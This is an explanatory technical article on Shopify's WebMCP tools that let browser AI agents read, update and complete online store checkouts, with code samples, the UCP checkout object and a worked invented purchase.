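# Shopify's WebMCP checkout tools for AI agents in the browser

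## What Shopify released in September 2026

Shopify's WebMCP checkout tools are software functions that let an AI agent in a person's web browser complete a purchase on an online store's checkout page. Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online stores, released three of them on 28 September 2026. An agent uses `get_checkout` to read the current state of the checkout, including its items, totals and delivery options. It uses `update_checkout` to change the buyer's contact details, delivery address and method, discount codes and payment, and `complete_checkout` to place the order once the buyer has agreed.

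Of the new tools, only `update_checkout` does work similar to the autofill that browsers have long used to enter names and addresses on forms. An agent needs `get_checkout` before it can tell the buyer what the order will cost or which details are still missing, and `complete_checkout` commits the buyer to a purchase. Press reports at the time emphasized the purchase. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, wrote that the release lets agents update a checkout and place the order after the buyer confirms it. Loupia (2026), in *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur*, told French readers that they could now hand an agent an entire purchase, including payment.

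### The software and standards involved

Shopify (2026) reports having millions of merchants, its term for the businesses on its platform. The company hosts most of their stores and runs the checkout, but it does not sell the goods. According to Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents*, the merchant is always the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale, even when an agent places the order.

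A browser agent is an AI system that acts for a person inside a web browser. One example is Google's auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome. In Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026), Yoav Weiss uses the term "co-browsing" for an agent working alongside the buyer in a real browser session on the merchant's own site. The browser may run on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and the agent may work mostly in the background until it needs the buyer's attention. These agents usually rely on page operation, which means that they take screenshots or read the page's code, find the right button or field, and then click and type. In Shopify's test, calling tools was faster, cheaper and more reliable than page operation.

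A tool here is a named function with a description and a defined input format. The agent's AI model reads the descriptions, picks the tool that fits the buyer's request and supplies the inputs. The function then runs and returns structured data. For example, an agent can add two shirts to a cart by calling `update_cart` with the product and quantity, instead of finding a button on the page.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how AI systems call tools that a server offers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. According to the MACH Alliance, a software trade association, most of the industry adopted it within about a year. The e-commerce vendor Vortex IQ lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division among the adopters. A foundation under the Linux Foundation now governs the standard.

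WebMCP applies the same idea to the web page. A page registers its tools with the browser, and an agent in that browser can discover and call them. An agent using MCP can deal with a store's server while no page is open, whereas one using WebMCP acts on the page the buyer has open, and so on the buyer's own cart and session. Engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted the proposal, and Chrome has run a trial of it since June 2026, as McSaveney reports in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026). It remains a proposed standard, and so far agents can use it only in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and Microsoft's Edge.

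WebMCP lets a page offer tools but doesn't specify what a shopping tool should accept or return. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard developed by Shopify, Google and others, defines the data and steps of a purchase made through an agent. The Letter Two's *Shopify and Google Develop New Open Protocol That Could Make AI Shopping* (2026) covered the announcement in January 2026. According to MarTech's *Shopify wants to put commerce inside every AI conversation*, UCP is meant to spare retailers from building a separate integration for every AI system. Shopify claimed more than 20 retailers and platforms as backers, and the protocol works with any payment processor.

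UCP's checkout rules centre on the checkout object, a structured record of a checkout's items, totals, delivery options, status and messages. The specification, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), also defines five operations on a checkout: create, get, update, complete and cancel. Shopify offers all five through Checkout MCP, its server-side checkout tools, which an agent calls without opening the merchant's page. The September release brought get, update and complete into the browser with the same names and checkout object. An agent in the browser does not need to create a checkout, because it works on the one already open in the tab. It also cannot cancel a checkout. Shopify recommends Checkout MCP to developers and advises them to use the browser tools only when their agent is already operating in the buyer's browser.

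Shop Pay is Shopify's payment wallet. It stores a buyer's cards and addresses so that the buyer does not have to retype them at each store, and merchants get it as part of Shopify Payments, the company's payment service. The wallet matters here because an agent cannot enter a new card number through the tools. McSaveney explains that the agent can either pay with a card the buyer has saved in Shop Pay, or fill in a guest's billing address and leave the buyer to choose the payment method.

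### From the storefront to the checkout

Shopify began with the storefront, the part of a merchant's site where buyers browse products and fill a cart. In mid-July 2026, nekuda, a company that makes a shopping extension for Chrome, reported in *🚨 Breaking 🚨 Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP* that a new script had appeared on thousands of Shopify stores over the previous few days. Shopify had not announced it. nekuda checked the sites of Reebok, Steve Madden, Fenty Beauty and several other brands by hand and found the same ten tools on all of them. Every page of a store carried all ten tools, and nekuda found that some tools broke on some pages as a result.

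One script could reach so many stores at once because most merchants use themes written in Liquid, Shopify's template language, and Shopify renders every page of those stores. Larger or more technical merchants sometimes run their own storefronts using Hydrogen, Shopify's framework for this purpose. They had to update Hydrogen and deploy the new version themselves before their stores offered any tools.

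nekuda also sorted the ten tools by what an agent could bring about with them. Some answered questions, such as a search of the catalogue or a question about returns. Others acted on the page: they changed the cart, opened the buyer's order history or took the buyer to checkout. nekuda had a further category, "transact", for tools that move money or create a commitment that is hard to reverse. None of the ten belonged in it, and the buyer still had to make the purchase.

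Shopify announced the tools on 5 August in its developer changelog entry *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026). It had created the entry on 14 July, about when nekuda noticed the script. The announcement described the tools as live on 5 August, but the entry lists 21 August as its effective date. nekuda had already used the tools on live stores in July, so they worked before either date. The 21 August date may mark the end of a gradual roll-out, but Shopify does not explain it. Weiss later dated the storefront release only to August.

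With the August tools, an agent could get a buyer as far as the checkout page. Suppose a buyer wants a blue raincoat in a medium. The agent calls `search_catalog`, which returns matching products with prices and availability, and then `get_product`, which returns the sizes and colours in stock. It can call `show_variant` to put the blue one on the buyer's screen. It then adds the coat to the cart with `update_cart` and takes the buyer to the checkout page with `proceed_to_checkout`. As the trade publication Search Engine Journal pointed out in August, `proceed_to_checkout` did not complete the purchase. The buyer had to enter the address, choose delivery and place the order by hand, or the agent had to do so by operating the page.

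Since 28 September, the list of tools has changed when the buyer moves from the storefront to an eligible checkout, where the agent finds `get_checkout`, `update_checkout` and `complete_checkout`. In the raincoat example, the agent can now read the checkout, enter the buyer's address, select a delivery option and try a discount code. It then shows the buyer the order and the total, asks for permission and places the order. `complete_checkout` was the first Shopify browser tool in nekuda's "transact" category.

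Gil Greenberg, a product manager on Shopify's agent shopping team, gave speed as the reason for the release: "Shopping with an agent shouldn't feel like watching paint dry." One week earlier, Amazon had started blocking Meta's shopping agent from its store, so the two largest names in Western online retail were taking opposite approaches to shopping agents.

Merchants had nothing to install. Shopify wrote in the changelog entry, as McSaveney quotes it, that the checkout tools "don't expose a new API or require merchant configuration." McSaveney, writing in mid-October for store owners in New Zealand, added that Shopify's documentation described no way to turn them off. Shopify has since documented a setting that removes the storefront tools from Hydrogen storefronts, but not one for Liquid themes. Some checkouts, including those for business-to-business orders and those embedded in another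 company's app or site, never received the tools. In those checkouts, the buyer completes the purchase on the page.

### From three tools to five

By late November 2026, the number of checkout tools had grown from three to five. Shopify's developer reference page, *Web MCP tools*, lists `navigate_checkout` and `navigate_to_storefront` alongside the original three. Both new tools move the buyer's tab from one page to another, and neither changes an order or pays for it.

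`navigate_to_storefront` takes the tab from the checkout back to the store. An agent needs this because it cannot change the items in an order with `update_checkout`. If the buyer sees the order at checkout and decides on a large raincoat after all, the agent has to return to the storefront, correct the cart and proceed to checkout again. Shopify had added the tool by 24 October, the date of an earlier version of its *WebMCP tools* reference page that mentions it, but the exact day is uncertain. Shopify's *Changelog* (2026) has a September entry for "WebMCP support for checkout", but its titles, which run into October, include no separate entry for the navigation tool.

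`navigate_checkout` applies only to the three-page checkout, an older layout that splits checkout into successive steps. The agent uses it to move to the next step or back to an earlier one. Shopify probably added it later than `navigate_to_storefront`. In mid-October McSaveney reported that the tools did not appear on three-page checkouts unless the buyer used Shop Pay, and a tool for moving through those pages would have had little use until that changed. This suggests Shopify added it between mid-October and late November, though it has not published a date.

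Shopify revised the storefront tools over the same months. The table lists the tools in the August announcement alongside those on the reference page in late November.

| Purpose | August 2026 | Late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding products | `search_catalog`, `browse_store`, `get_product`, `show_variant` | The same four |
| Managing the cart | `get_cart`, `update_cart`, `cancel_cart` | The same three, and `create_cart` |
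| Going to checkout or past orders | `proceed_to_checkout`, `manage_orders` | The same two |
| Learning about the store | `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` | `ask_business`, `get_ucp_profile` |
| Acting in the checkout | None | `get_checkout`, `update_checkout`, `complete_checkout`, `navigate_checkout`, `navigate_to_storefront` |

Most of the storefront changes brought the browser tools closer to UCP. With `create_cart`, the four cart tools in the browser now have the same names as the four Shopify offers to agents on a server. `get_ucp_profile` returns the store's UCP profile, a public description of the services and payment methods the store supports. An agent can use this profile to continue the purchase over UCP.

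`update_cart` kept its name, but its behavior changed. In October, an agent could use it to add an item, change a quantity or remove something, and the tool returned options to choose from if the request was ambiguous. By late November, the agent had to send the complete list of items that the cart should hold, and the tool removed anything not on the list. If the cart holds a raincoat and an agent tries to add a hat by sending only the hat, the tool will delete the raincoat. As a separate safeguard, if the buyer has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool alters nothing and returns the current cart.

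## How the checkout page offers its tools to an agent

Any website can offer tools through WebMCP, and its developers decide which ones. As with any other site, Shopify's checkout page registers its tools, and the agent then lists them and calls the one it needs.

### Registering a tool

The page's JavaScript registers a tool by calling `registerTool()` with a name, a description, an input schema and a function. The schema lists the tool's inputs and their types. The example below is a simplified tool for a shop that sells a raincoat in three sizes. It follows the pattern that *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) sets out for Chrome developers, and is not Shopify's own code.

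```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "check_stock",
  description: "Check whether this raincoat is in stock in a given size.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      size: { type: "string", enum: ["small", "medium", "large"] }
    },
    required: ["size"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: async ({ size }) => {
    const count = await lookUpStock(size);
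    return { size: size, inStock: count > 0 };
  }
});
```

`document` is the browser's object for the open page, and `modelContext` is the part that WebMCP adds to it. The agent's AI model chooses a tool by its `description`, which is ordinary text, and the agent calls the tool by its `name`. The `inputSchema` here specifies one input, `size`, which must be one of three words and which the agent has to supply because it is on the `required` list.

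`execute` holds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. In this example, it calls `lookUpStock`, a function the shop would have written for its own page, and returns the size and whether that size is in stock.

The `annotations` are optional hints about how a tool behaves. `readOnlyHint` tells the agent that a tool only looks something up, so calling it changes nothing. Klepper and Beaufort list three others:

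- `consequentialHint` marks a tool with serious or irreversible effects, such as booking a flight, so that the browser or agent can ask the user to confirm first.
- `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose output may include text from outsiders, such as product reviews.
- `debugging` marks a tool meant for developers, which a shopping agent can ignore.

### Finding and calling a tool

The agent's software needs only a few lines of code to find this tool and call it:

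```js
const tools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
const tool = tools.find(
  (t) => t.name === "check_stock" && t.origin === location.origin
);
const result = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  tool,
  JSON.stringify({ size: "medium" })
);
const answer = JSON.parse(result);
```

`getTools()` returns the available tools in alphabetical order. Each entry includes the tool's name, description, input schema and origin, which is roughly the web address of the site that registered it. The next statement selects the tool with the right name and origin. `executeTool()` then runs it with the input "medium". `JSON.stringify()` turns that input into JSON, a text format for structured data, and `JSON.parse()` turns the returned text into data the agent can use.

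Shopify advises agent developers to match a tool's window as well as its name and origin. A page can embed other pages in frames, and two frames could offer tools with the same name.

An agent's developers write this code once, and it works with any tool. During a purchase, the code gives the AI model the list of tools, and the model responds with a tool's name and inputs. The code then calls the tool and passes the result to the model, which decides what to do next.

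Shopify's browser tools run on the page, in the buyer's own session, so they do not accept a password or access token as an input. What a tool can do depends on the page, the session and the state of the checkout. An agent that uses Checkout MCP instead has to authenticate itself or sign its requests. It also has to give the ID of the checkout it is changing, which the browser tools do not need.

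Because the tools run on the page, they also trigger the store's usual behavior. The storefront's cart tools call the same functions that Shopify apps use to change the cart. If a store's theme opens a side panel whenever the cart changes, the panel also opens when an agent makes the change. At checkout, the page runs its normal validation on the agent's changes and shows them to the buyer.

Shopify's checkout tools `get_checkout`, `update_checkout` and `complete_checkout` return the checkout object, or an error object if the call fails. Its storefront tools instead return a short text summary along with structured data.

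The agent can also cancel a running call. The browser then sends the function a signal, which the function can use to stop work such as a slow network request.

### Turning HTML forms into tools

WebMCP has a second interface, which lets developers turn an existing HTML form into a tool without writing a function. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) covers both interfaces for the Edge browser. A form for tracking a parcel could look like this:

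```html
<form toolname="track_parcel"
      tooldescription="Find out where a parcel is.">
  <label for="parcel">Parcel number</label>
  <input id="parcel" name="parcel" required>
  <button type="submit">Track</button>
</form>
```

The `toolname` and `tooldescription` attributes make the form a tool, and the browser builds the input schema from the form's fields. Here the schema has one required input, the parcel number. The browser describes that input to the agent using the field's label, unless the developer supplies another description with `toolparamdescription`.

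*Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that when an agent calls the tool, the browser brings the form into focus and fills in its fields. The user can see the completed form and has to click the submit button. A developer can add `toolautosubmit` to have the browser submit the form without that click. The page can check the `agentInvoked` value to find out whether an agent triggered the submission.

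Shopify's storefronts use the JavaScript interface, through which the script that nekuda found in July registers the tools. The checkout tools almost certainly use it too. `get_checkout` reads information and has no form to fill in, and a single call to `update_checkout` can change an address, a delivery option and a discount code together. The form interface better suits a simple task that already has its own form, such as a search or a support request.

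### Changes to the interface

Sites can use WebMCP with ordinary visitors through an origin trial, in which Chrome lets participating sites try an experimental feature. The trial began with Chrome 149 (Chrome for Developers, 2026). Developers can also turn WebMCP on in their own copy of Chrome for testing. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* describes the feature as a progressive enhancement, meaning a page can add tools and still work normally in browsers that do not support them.

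The interface has changed, and code written for one version may not work with another. An early draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* specification placed `modelContext` on `navigator`, the browser's object for information about itself, but it has since moved to `document`. Some developers support both versions. For example, the code on specification.website checks for `document.modelContext` first and tries `navigator.modelContext` if that is missing.

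The input format is changing too. In Chrome 153, an agent must pass its inputs to `executeTool()` as a JSON string, as in the example above. Passing a JavaScript object instead fails with the error "Failed to parse input arguments". According to Shopify, Chrome plans to accept objects in version 155 and to deprecate strings. The agent would then pass `{ size: "medium" }` directly, without `JSON.stringify()`. An agent that must work in both versions needs code for both formats.

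The field that identifies where a tool comes from has changed names. Klepper and Beaufort called it `window` in mid-October and `source` by 26 November, although Shopify still instructed developers to match the window.

Chrome 159 adds an optional output schema, which describes the data that a tool returns. Without one, a developer who wants to tell the agent what to expect has to do so in the tool's description. With a schema, the agent can also check the result and report an error to its model if a field is missing or has the wrong type. Klepper and Beaufort recommend output schemas for tools that return many fields, which would include `get_checkout`. They advise against schemas for simple lookups and for tools that mainly move the user to another page, because the model has to process the extra text.

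### Moving between the storefront and the checkout

As nekuda noted, a website can give each page its own tools, such as a size guide on a product page. Shopify's storefront pages all share one set of tools, but Shopify says an eligible checkout replaces that set with the checkout tools.

In the raincoat example, the agent calls `proceed_to_checkout`, which checks that the cart is not empty and then opens the checkout page in the same tab. The storefront page closes, and its tools disappear with it. The checkout page then loads and registers the checkout tools. If the agent kept using its old list of tools, it might try to call `update_cart`, which is no longer available.

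If the page changes before `proceed_to_checkout` can return a result, `executeTool()` returns `null`. This does not mean that the tool failed. The agent should check which page is now open and list the tools again before it tries anything else.

The browser also sends out an event called `toolchange` when the list of tools changes. An agent can listen for this event and update its list:

```js
let currentTools = await document.modelContext.getTools();

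document.modelContext.addEventListener("toolchange", async () => {
  currentTools = await document.modelContext.getTools();
});
```

The first line gets the tools that are already available. The rest adds a listener that runs `getTools()` again whenever the list changes. The agent has to add this listener on each new page, because the browser creates a new `document` for each one.

If an agent checks for tools before the page has finished registering them, it may conclude that the checkout has none and hand the purchase to the buyer too early. Chrome 160 adds a function, `waitForToolsUntil()`, that lets a page signal that it is still registering tools. Agents then wait up to 10 seconds for the page to finish.

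When the agent calls `navigate_to_storefront`, the tab returns to the store and the storefront tools become available again. The tool returns a short acknowledgement, or `null` if the page changes first. Shopify offers the tool only for stores with an online storefront.

The buyer may need to do something on the checkout page, such as log in to Shop Pay, complete a bank's security check or review part of the order. Shopify advises agents to list the tools again afterwards and call `get_checkout`, so that they continue from the current state of the order.

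### Checkouts without tools

Some Shopify checkouts register no tools at all:

- business-to-business checkouts
- checkouts embedded in another company's site or app, and those that use Shopify's software development kits for mobile apps
- checkouts that contain goods from another shop
- draft orders, which a merchant prepares for a buyer
- edits to an existing order
- payment collection, where the merchant asks for money owed on an order

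Suppose a company wants an agent to buy raincoats for its staff through a store's business-to-business checkout. The agent can use the storefront tools to find the coats and add them to the cart, then call `proceed_to_checkout`, but the page that opens has no checkout tools. Shopify wants the agent to then ask the buyer to complete the purchase on the page, and tells agents not to get around a tool's limits by operating the page's controls themselves.

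Shopify does not give a reason for each exclusion. It may exclude embedded checkouts partly because of how WebMCP treats frames. A frame from another site can register tools only if the page containing it allows this, so Shopify could not make tools available in every embedded checkout by changing only its own code. Shopify also has a separate system for embedded checkouts, the Embedded Checkout Protocol, which lets an agent's developer show a merchant's checkout inside the agent's own interface.

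Even on an eligible checkout, an agent cannot use Shopify's tools to operate features added by apps the merchant has installed. If one of these apps asks the buyer to make a choice, the buyer has to make it on the page.

### Three-page checkouts

On a three-page checkout, the agent moves between the steps with `navigate_checkout`. After entering the raincoat buyer's address, for example, it can call the tool to continue to delivery. If the buyer then notices a mistake in the address, the agent can use the same tool to go back. The available tools depend on the page, so the agent should refresh its list after each move.

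The restriction to Shop Pay buyers that McSaveney reported in October may no longer apply. By late November, Shopify listed `navigate_checkout` for "eligible" three-page checkouts and did not list that layout among its exclusions. The word "eligible" could mean that some three-page checkouts still have no tools, so an agent has to check the list of tools rather than rely on the layout alone.

### Gaps that Shopify's engineers found

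Shopify is working on the WebMCP specification with Google and Microsoft. Yoav Weiss, who helped prepare Shopify's storefront tools for release, became more involved in this work as the team found gaps in the proposal. *Why WebMCP matters* (Weiss, 2026) lists several questions that the standard's developers had to answer. By October, they had settled two of these questions: who can register tools on a page, and which kinds of agents can use those tools.

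Web pages often include frames from other companies, such as payment forms or customer support chats. Under the agreed approach, the main page decides which of these frames may register tools. In Chrome, the page grants permission by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame's HTML. Even then, code on other sites can't see the frame's tools unless the frame lists those sites as allowed to use them. An agent running on one of those sites must also request the frame's tools specifically.

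The developers decided to support agents built into the browser, agents in browser extensions and agents that run inside a web page. A buyer could therefore have more than one agent active on the same page, and one could overwrite another's work if, for instance, both tried to change the delivery address.

Weiss had raised this issue, under the title "Agent negotiation", with the standards group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), an organization that develops web standards. According to W3C's record of a March 2026 meeting, the group's chair, Anssi Kostiainen, suggested considering a negotiation or locking system together with a list of permitted agents. A lock would let one agent reserve the page while it works. The issue was then in the group's backlog.

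Weiss also asked for a better way to measure how well tools work for real users. A store can record that an agent called `update_checkout` five times and that the buyer then left, but those records don't show whether the agent was confused or the buyer changed their mind. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Weiss told the group in August that developers can already measure some activity on their own pages. But they also need to know which agents their visitors use, so they can test with the right ones, and whether those agents did what the user wanted.

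Weiss suggested that timestamps could help, along with something like the user agent string, the text a browser sends to websites to identify itself. Dominic Farolino, another participant, preferred a broader system that would also cover agents on sites without WebMCP. A site would register a web address, and the browser would send reports of agents' activity to that address. Weiss pointed out that these reports would be separate from the user's session and that developers would have to build a system to collect them. The group adopted neither idea, but Weiss agreed to explore proposals for the reporting system.

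Testing before release is also difficult. Developers can use `webmcp-evals`, an existing set of evaluation tools, to check whether an AI model chooses the right tool and supplies suitable inputs. But a shopping agent also has its own instructions, security checks and software for calling tools, any of which can affect how it behaves on a checkout page. For example, an agent might fail to refresh its list of tools after `proceed_to_checkout`, even though its model can use every checkout tool correctly. Weiss wrote in October that developers had no way to run these evaluations on real, representative agents.

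Another open question is how a website can get a clear signal from the human user. A tool call comes from the agent, so it doesn't prove that the buyer agreed to it. This matters most for `complete_checkout`, which relies on the agent to ask for the buyer's permission before placing the order.

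## Reading and changing a checkout: get_checkout and update_checkout

`get_checkout` and `update_checkout` both return the checkout object, UCP's structured record of a checkout. To change the checkout, the agent sends `update_checkout` new values for some of the object's fields.

### What the checkout object contains

The browser tools use the same checkout object as Checkout MCP, Shopify's server-side tools, but in the browser `update_checkout` can change only part of it.

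| Field | Contents | Can `update_checkout` change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `line_items` | The products in the order, with prices and quantities | No, the tool ignores this field |
| `totals` | The subtotal, delivery charge, tax and total | Only by changing something that affects the price |
| `buyer` | The buyer's email address or phone number | Yes |
| `fulfillment` | The delivery address and options | Yes |
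| `discounts` | Discount codes and the reductions they produce | Yes, the codes |
| Declared fields | Extra information an order needs, such as a customs code | Yes |
| `payment` | The buyer's payment methods | Yes |
| `status` | Whether the order is ready to place | No, the checkout sets it |
| `messages` | Problems and notices | No, the checkout writes them |
| `attribution` | The advertisement or website that led to the sale | No, the tool ignores this field |

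The object also gives the currency, the checkout's expiry time, and links to the merchant's privacy policy and terms of service. It includes the UCP version, identified by date, because the format changes over time. The sample object in Shopify's *Complete checkout* tutorial uses the version of 11 January 2026, while Shopify's newer samples use the version of 25 August.

### Items and totals

Each entry in `line_items` has an ID, a product, a price and a quantity. Prices are whole numbers in the currency's minor unit (cents for US dollars). In Shopify's server-side samples for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a sweater is priced at 8900, or $89.00, and the subtotal for two is 17800. Whole numbers avoid the rounding errors that computers can make with decimal fractions.

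The agent has to convert these numbers before showing them to the buyer, and the conversion depends on the currency. The Japanese yen has no minor unit in use, so a price of 8900 means ¥8,900.

`totals` is a list in which each entry has a type, an amount and a label to show the buyer. Early in a checkout, the list may leave out part of the cost, so an agent that gave the buyer the subtotal as the price could understate it. For example, two of Shopify's samples show the same order of two sweaters. In the sample without a delivery address, the only entry is the subtotal of $178.00. In the sample with an address in Brooklyn, the list also has $5.00 for shipping and $14.66 in tax, for a total of $197.66.

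One of these samples contains a mistake that could affect developers who use it as test data. Its subtotal, shipping and tax add up to $101.52, but it lists the total as $100.52.

### Contact details, delivery, discounts and payment

The `buyer` field holds an email address or a phone number, and the merchant's settings determine which one the checkout needs. In the server-side samples, the field can also separately record the buyer's consent to marketing emails, marketing texts, analytics and the sale of personal data. Shopify's description of the browser tool mentions contact details but not consent, so an agent shouldn't assume that it can sign the buyer up for a newsletter, or opt them out of one, through `update_checkout`.

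`fulfillment` contains one or more delivery methods. Each method specifies the items it applies to and a destination, with separate fields for the name, street, city, region, postcode and country. Once the checkout has an address, it can offer delivery options, each with an ID, a name and a price. The agent chooses an option by sending that option's ID.

`discounts` separates the codes someone has entered from the discounts the checkout has applied. These can differ because a code may have expired or may not cover the products in the order. The agent should check the applied discounts and the new total to find out whether a code worked.

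`payment` can include the buyer's saved cards. The Universal Commerce Protocol specification represents a saved card as an ID and a few details that help the buyer recognize it. The agent does not receive the card number, and the merchant's system looks up the card when the buyer selects it. The object doesn't show whether a saved card is ready to charge, so the buyer may still have to enter something before paying.

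### Statuses and messages

Shopify lists three statuses for a checkout that is still in progress:

- `incomplete` means that the checkout lacks information or has a problem that the agent may be able to fix. A missing delivery address is an example.
- `requires_escalation` means that the buyer has to do something on the page, such as log in to Shop Pay.
- `ready_for_complete` means that the checkout has everything it needs. The agent can now ask the buyer for permission and place the order.

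The second status gives merchants a formal way to involve the buyer when they need a person to provide information or consent before they accept an order. According to Shopify, an agent that operates the page must work out such a requirement from what is on the screen. With the tools, the agent receives it as data.

UCP also has a `canceled` status, but it never appears in the browser because no browser tool cancels a checkout. If the buyer decides against the purchase, they can close the tab, or the agent can return to the storefront and empty the cart with `cancel_cart`.

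`messages` explains what is wrong. One of Shopify's samples contains this message:

```json
{
  "type": "warning",
  "code": "missing_shipping_address",
  "content": "Shipping address is required",
  "path": "$.fulfillment"
}
```

The `code` is for the agent's software, which can respond to a known code in a fixed way. The `content` is a sentence for people to read. The `path` identifies which part of the object has the problem, and the `$` at the start stands for the whole object.

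This message has the type `warning`, even though the buyer can't receive the order without an address. An agent that handles only errors would miss it. The agent also has to check the status, because another Shopify sample has the status `requires_escalation` and no messages.

### Reading a checkout

`get_checkout` returns the current checkout object during a purchase. An agent would normally call it on arriving at the checkout, since the page may already have the buyer's email address and delivery details. The agent can then ask only for what is missing.

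The agent should also read the checkout again after the buyer has used the page. If the buyer has chosen a different delivery option, for example, any total the agent gave them earlier is out of date.

After the purchase, Shopify takes the buyer to a confirmation page called the Thank you page. There, Shopify says, `get_checkout` returns the order receipt. An agent can use the receipt to tell the buyer that the order went through. If the page changed before the agent received the result of its last call, the agent can avoid a duplicate order by checking for a receipt before it tries to place the order again.

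### Changing a checkout

`update_checkout` accepts contact details, delivery information, discount codes, payment and declared fields. It returns a checkout object that shows the agent the new total and any remaining problems.

The checkout runs its normal validation on the agent's changes, so the agent can't use the tool to bypass a merchant's rules. For example, if a merchant doesn't deliver to Norway, the agent can't have an order shipped there by sending a Norwegian address.

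A buyer watching the page can see the address the agent entered and correct it if it is an old one. This check is weaker when the agent works in the background, because the buyer may not look at the page until the agent asks for permission to place the order.

`update_checkout` ignores two fields that an agent can set through Checkout MCP, one of which is `line_items`. For example, an agent written for Checkout MCP might reduce an order from two sweaters to one by sending a new quantity. In the browser, the tool with the same name would leave both sweaters in the order, so the agent should compare the items in the returned object with what the buyer asked for.

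The other is `attribution`. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference* describes it as information about where a sale came from, such as an advertising campaign or a click on a link. A company that runs a shopping agent might want to record that its agent brought in the sale, but it can't do so through `update_checkout`. Shopify doesn't explain the restriction. It may exist because, in a browser, the web address that brought the buyer to the store can already carry this information.

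A call can succeed and still return a checkout with a problem, which the agent can find in `status` and `messages`. An agent that checks only for an error object may tell the buyer that an address is fine when the checkout has not accepted it.

### An invented purchase

The following example is invented. Maya Lopez has two $18 mugs in her cart and a code for 10% off. The store offers standard delivery for $6 and express for $14. She lives in Oregon, which has no sales tax, so the example leaves tax out.

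The objects below use UCP's field names but omit many fields. When Maya's agent reaches the checkout, it calls `get_checkout` and receives this:

```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "currency": "USD",
  "line_items": [
    {
      "id": "line_1",
      "item": { "id": "mug_blue", "title": "Blue mug", "price": 1800 },
      "quantity": 2
    }
  ],
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 3600, "display_text": "Subtotal" }
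  ],
  "fulfillment": {},
  "messages": [
    {
      "type": "warning",
      "code": "missing_shipping_address",
      "content": "Shipping address is required",
      "path": "$.fulfillment"
    }
  ]
}
```

The mugs come to $36.00, but the agent can't give Maya a final price yet because the checkout has no delivery charge. It asks for her email address and delivery address, then sends them to `update_checkout` with the discount code:

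```json
{
  "buyer": { "email": "maya@example.com" },
  "fulfillment": {
    "methods": [
      {
        "type": "shipping",
        "line_item_ids": ["line_1"],
        "destinations": [
          {
            "first_name": "Maya",
            "last_name": "Lopez",
            "street_address": "100 Example Street",
            "address_locality": "Portland",
            "address_region": "OR",
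            "postal_code": "9720",
            "address_country": "US"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  },
  "discounts": { "codes": ["MUGS10"] }
}
```

`line_item_ids` tells the checkout which items to send to this address. It doesn't change the items themselves.

Maya has left a digit off her postcode. US postcodes have five digits, so the checkout rejects this one. The status remains `incomplete`, and the returned object contains a new message:

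```json
{
  "type": "error",
  "code": "invalid_postal_code",
  "content": "Enter a valid ZIP code",
  "path": "$.fulfillment.methods[0].destinations[0].postal_code"
}
```

Each `[0]` in the path means the first entry in a list, so the path points to the first destination's postcode. The agent can now ask Maya for just the postcode. It shouldn't guess the missing digit, because a wrong guess could be a valid postcode for somewhere else. It should also check whether the checkout accepted the discount code it sent in the same call.

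Maya gives the full postcode, 97205, and the agent sends the update again with the correction. The checkout now has an address and can offer both delivery options:

| | Standard | Express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two mugs at $18 | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| 10% discount | −$3.60 | −$3.60 |
| Delivery | $6.00 | $14.00 |
| Total | $38.40 | $46.40 |

The discount applies to the mugs but not to delivery. In this example, the checkout initially selects standard delivery, so the total in the object is 3840. The agent tells Maya that the order will cost $38.40, or $8.00 more with express delivery. She chooses express, and the agent calls `update_checkout` again with that option's ID, which changes the total to 4640.

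The address problem is gone, but the status is `incomplete` because the checkout still has no payment method. The status changes to `ready_for_complete` once the checkout has a usable payment method and needs nothing else from Maya.

### Fields left out of an update

When Maya chooses express delivery, her agent could send only that change to `update_checkout`. If the tool keeps the fields it doesn't receive, the total is $46.40. If it clears them, the checkout loses Maya's discount code and email address, and the total is $50.00.

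Checkout MCP clears any fields that an update leaves out. Shopify warns developers that an update on the server replaces the full state of the checkout, and that "there is no server-side merge of partial updates." An agent that changes the address through Checkout MCP must send the items and the buyer's contact details again, or the checkout loses them. The Universal Commerce Protocol has the same rule for its REST interface, which lets software manage a checkout through ordinary web requests.

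The browser tool's behavior is less clear. Shopify writes that `update_checkout` replaces contact details, delivery information, discount codes, declared fields and payment, but neither its overview of carts and checkout nor its tool list explains what happens to any of these that an agent leaves out. The tool might replace only what the agent sends and keep the rest, or it might replace all five together and clear anything missing.

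The browser tool may follow the server's rule and clear missing fields, since the two tools share a name and a checkout object. The storefront's `update_cart` also removes any item that the agent leaves off its list. However, the browser tool can't follow the rule completely, because it ignores `line_items`, so leaving out items doesn't remove them from the order. The server also makes an exception for the buyer's consent choices, which the checkout keeps if an agent leaves them out.

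Developers should check the request format in Shopify's separate Checkout WebMCP documentation and try a partial update on a test checkout. An agent that has to work under either rule can send the full set each time:

1. Call `get_checkout` immediately before the update.
2. Copy the current contact details, delivery information, discount codes, declared fields and payment.
3. Make the change the buyer asked for, and send everything together.
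4. Compare the returned object with the earlier one to make sure that nothing else has changed.

The agent can't always send a field back exactly as it received it. On the server, some details appear only in responses, and Shopify tells developers to remove them before sending an update. These include the buyer's country code and the details that describe a saved card. The browser tool may have similar restrictions.

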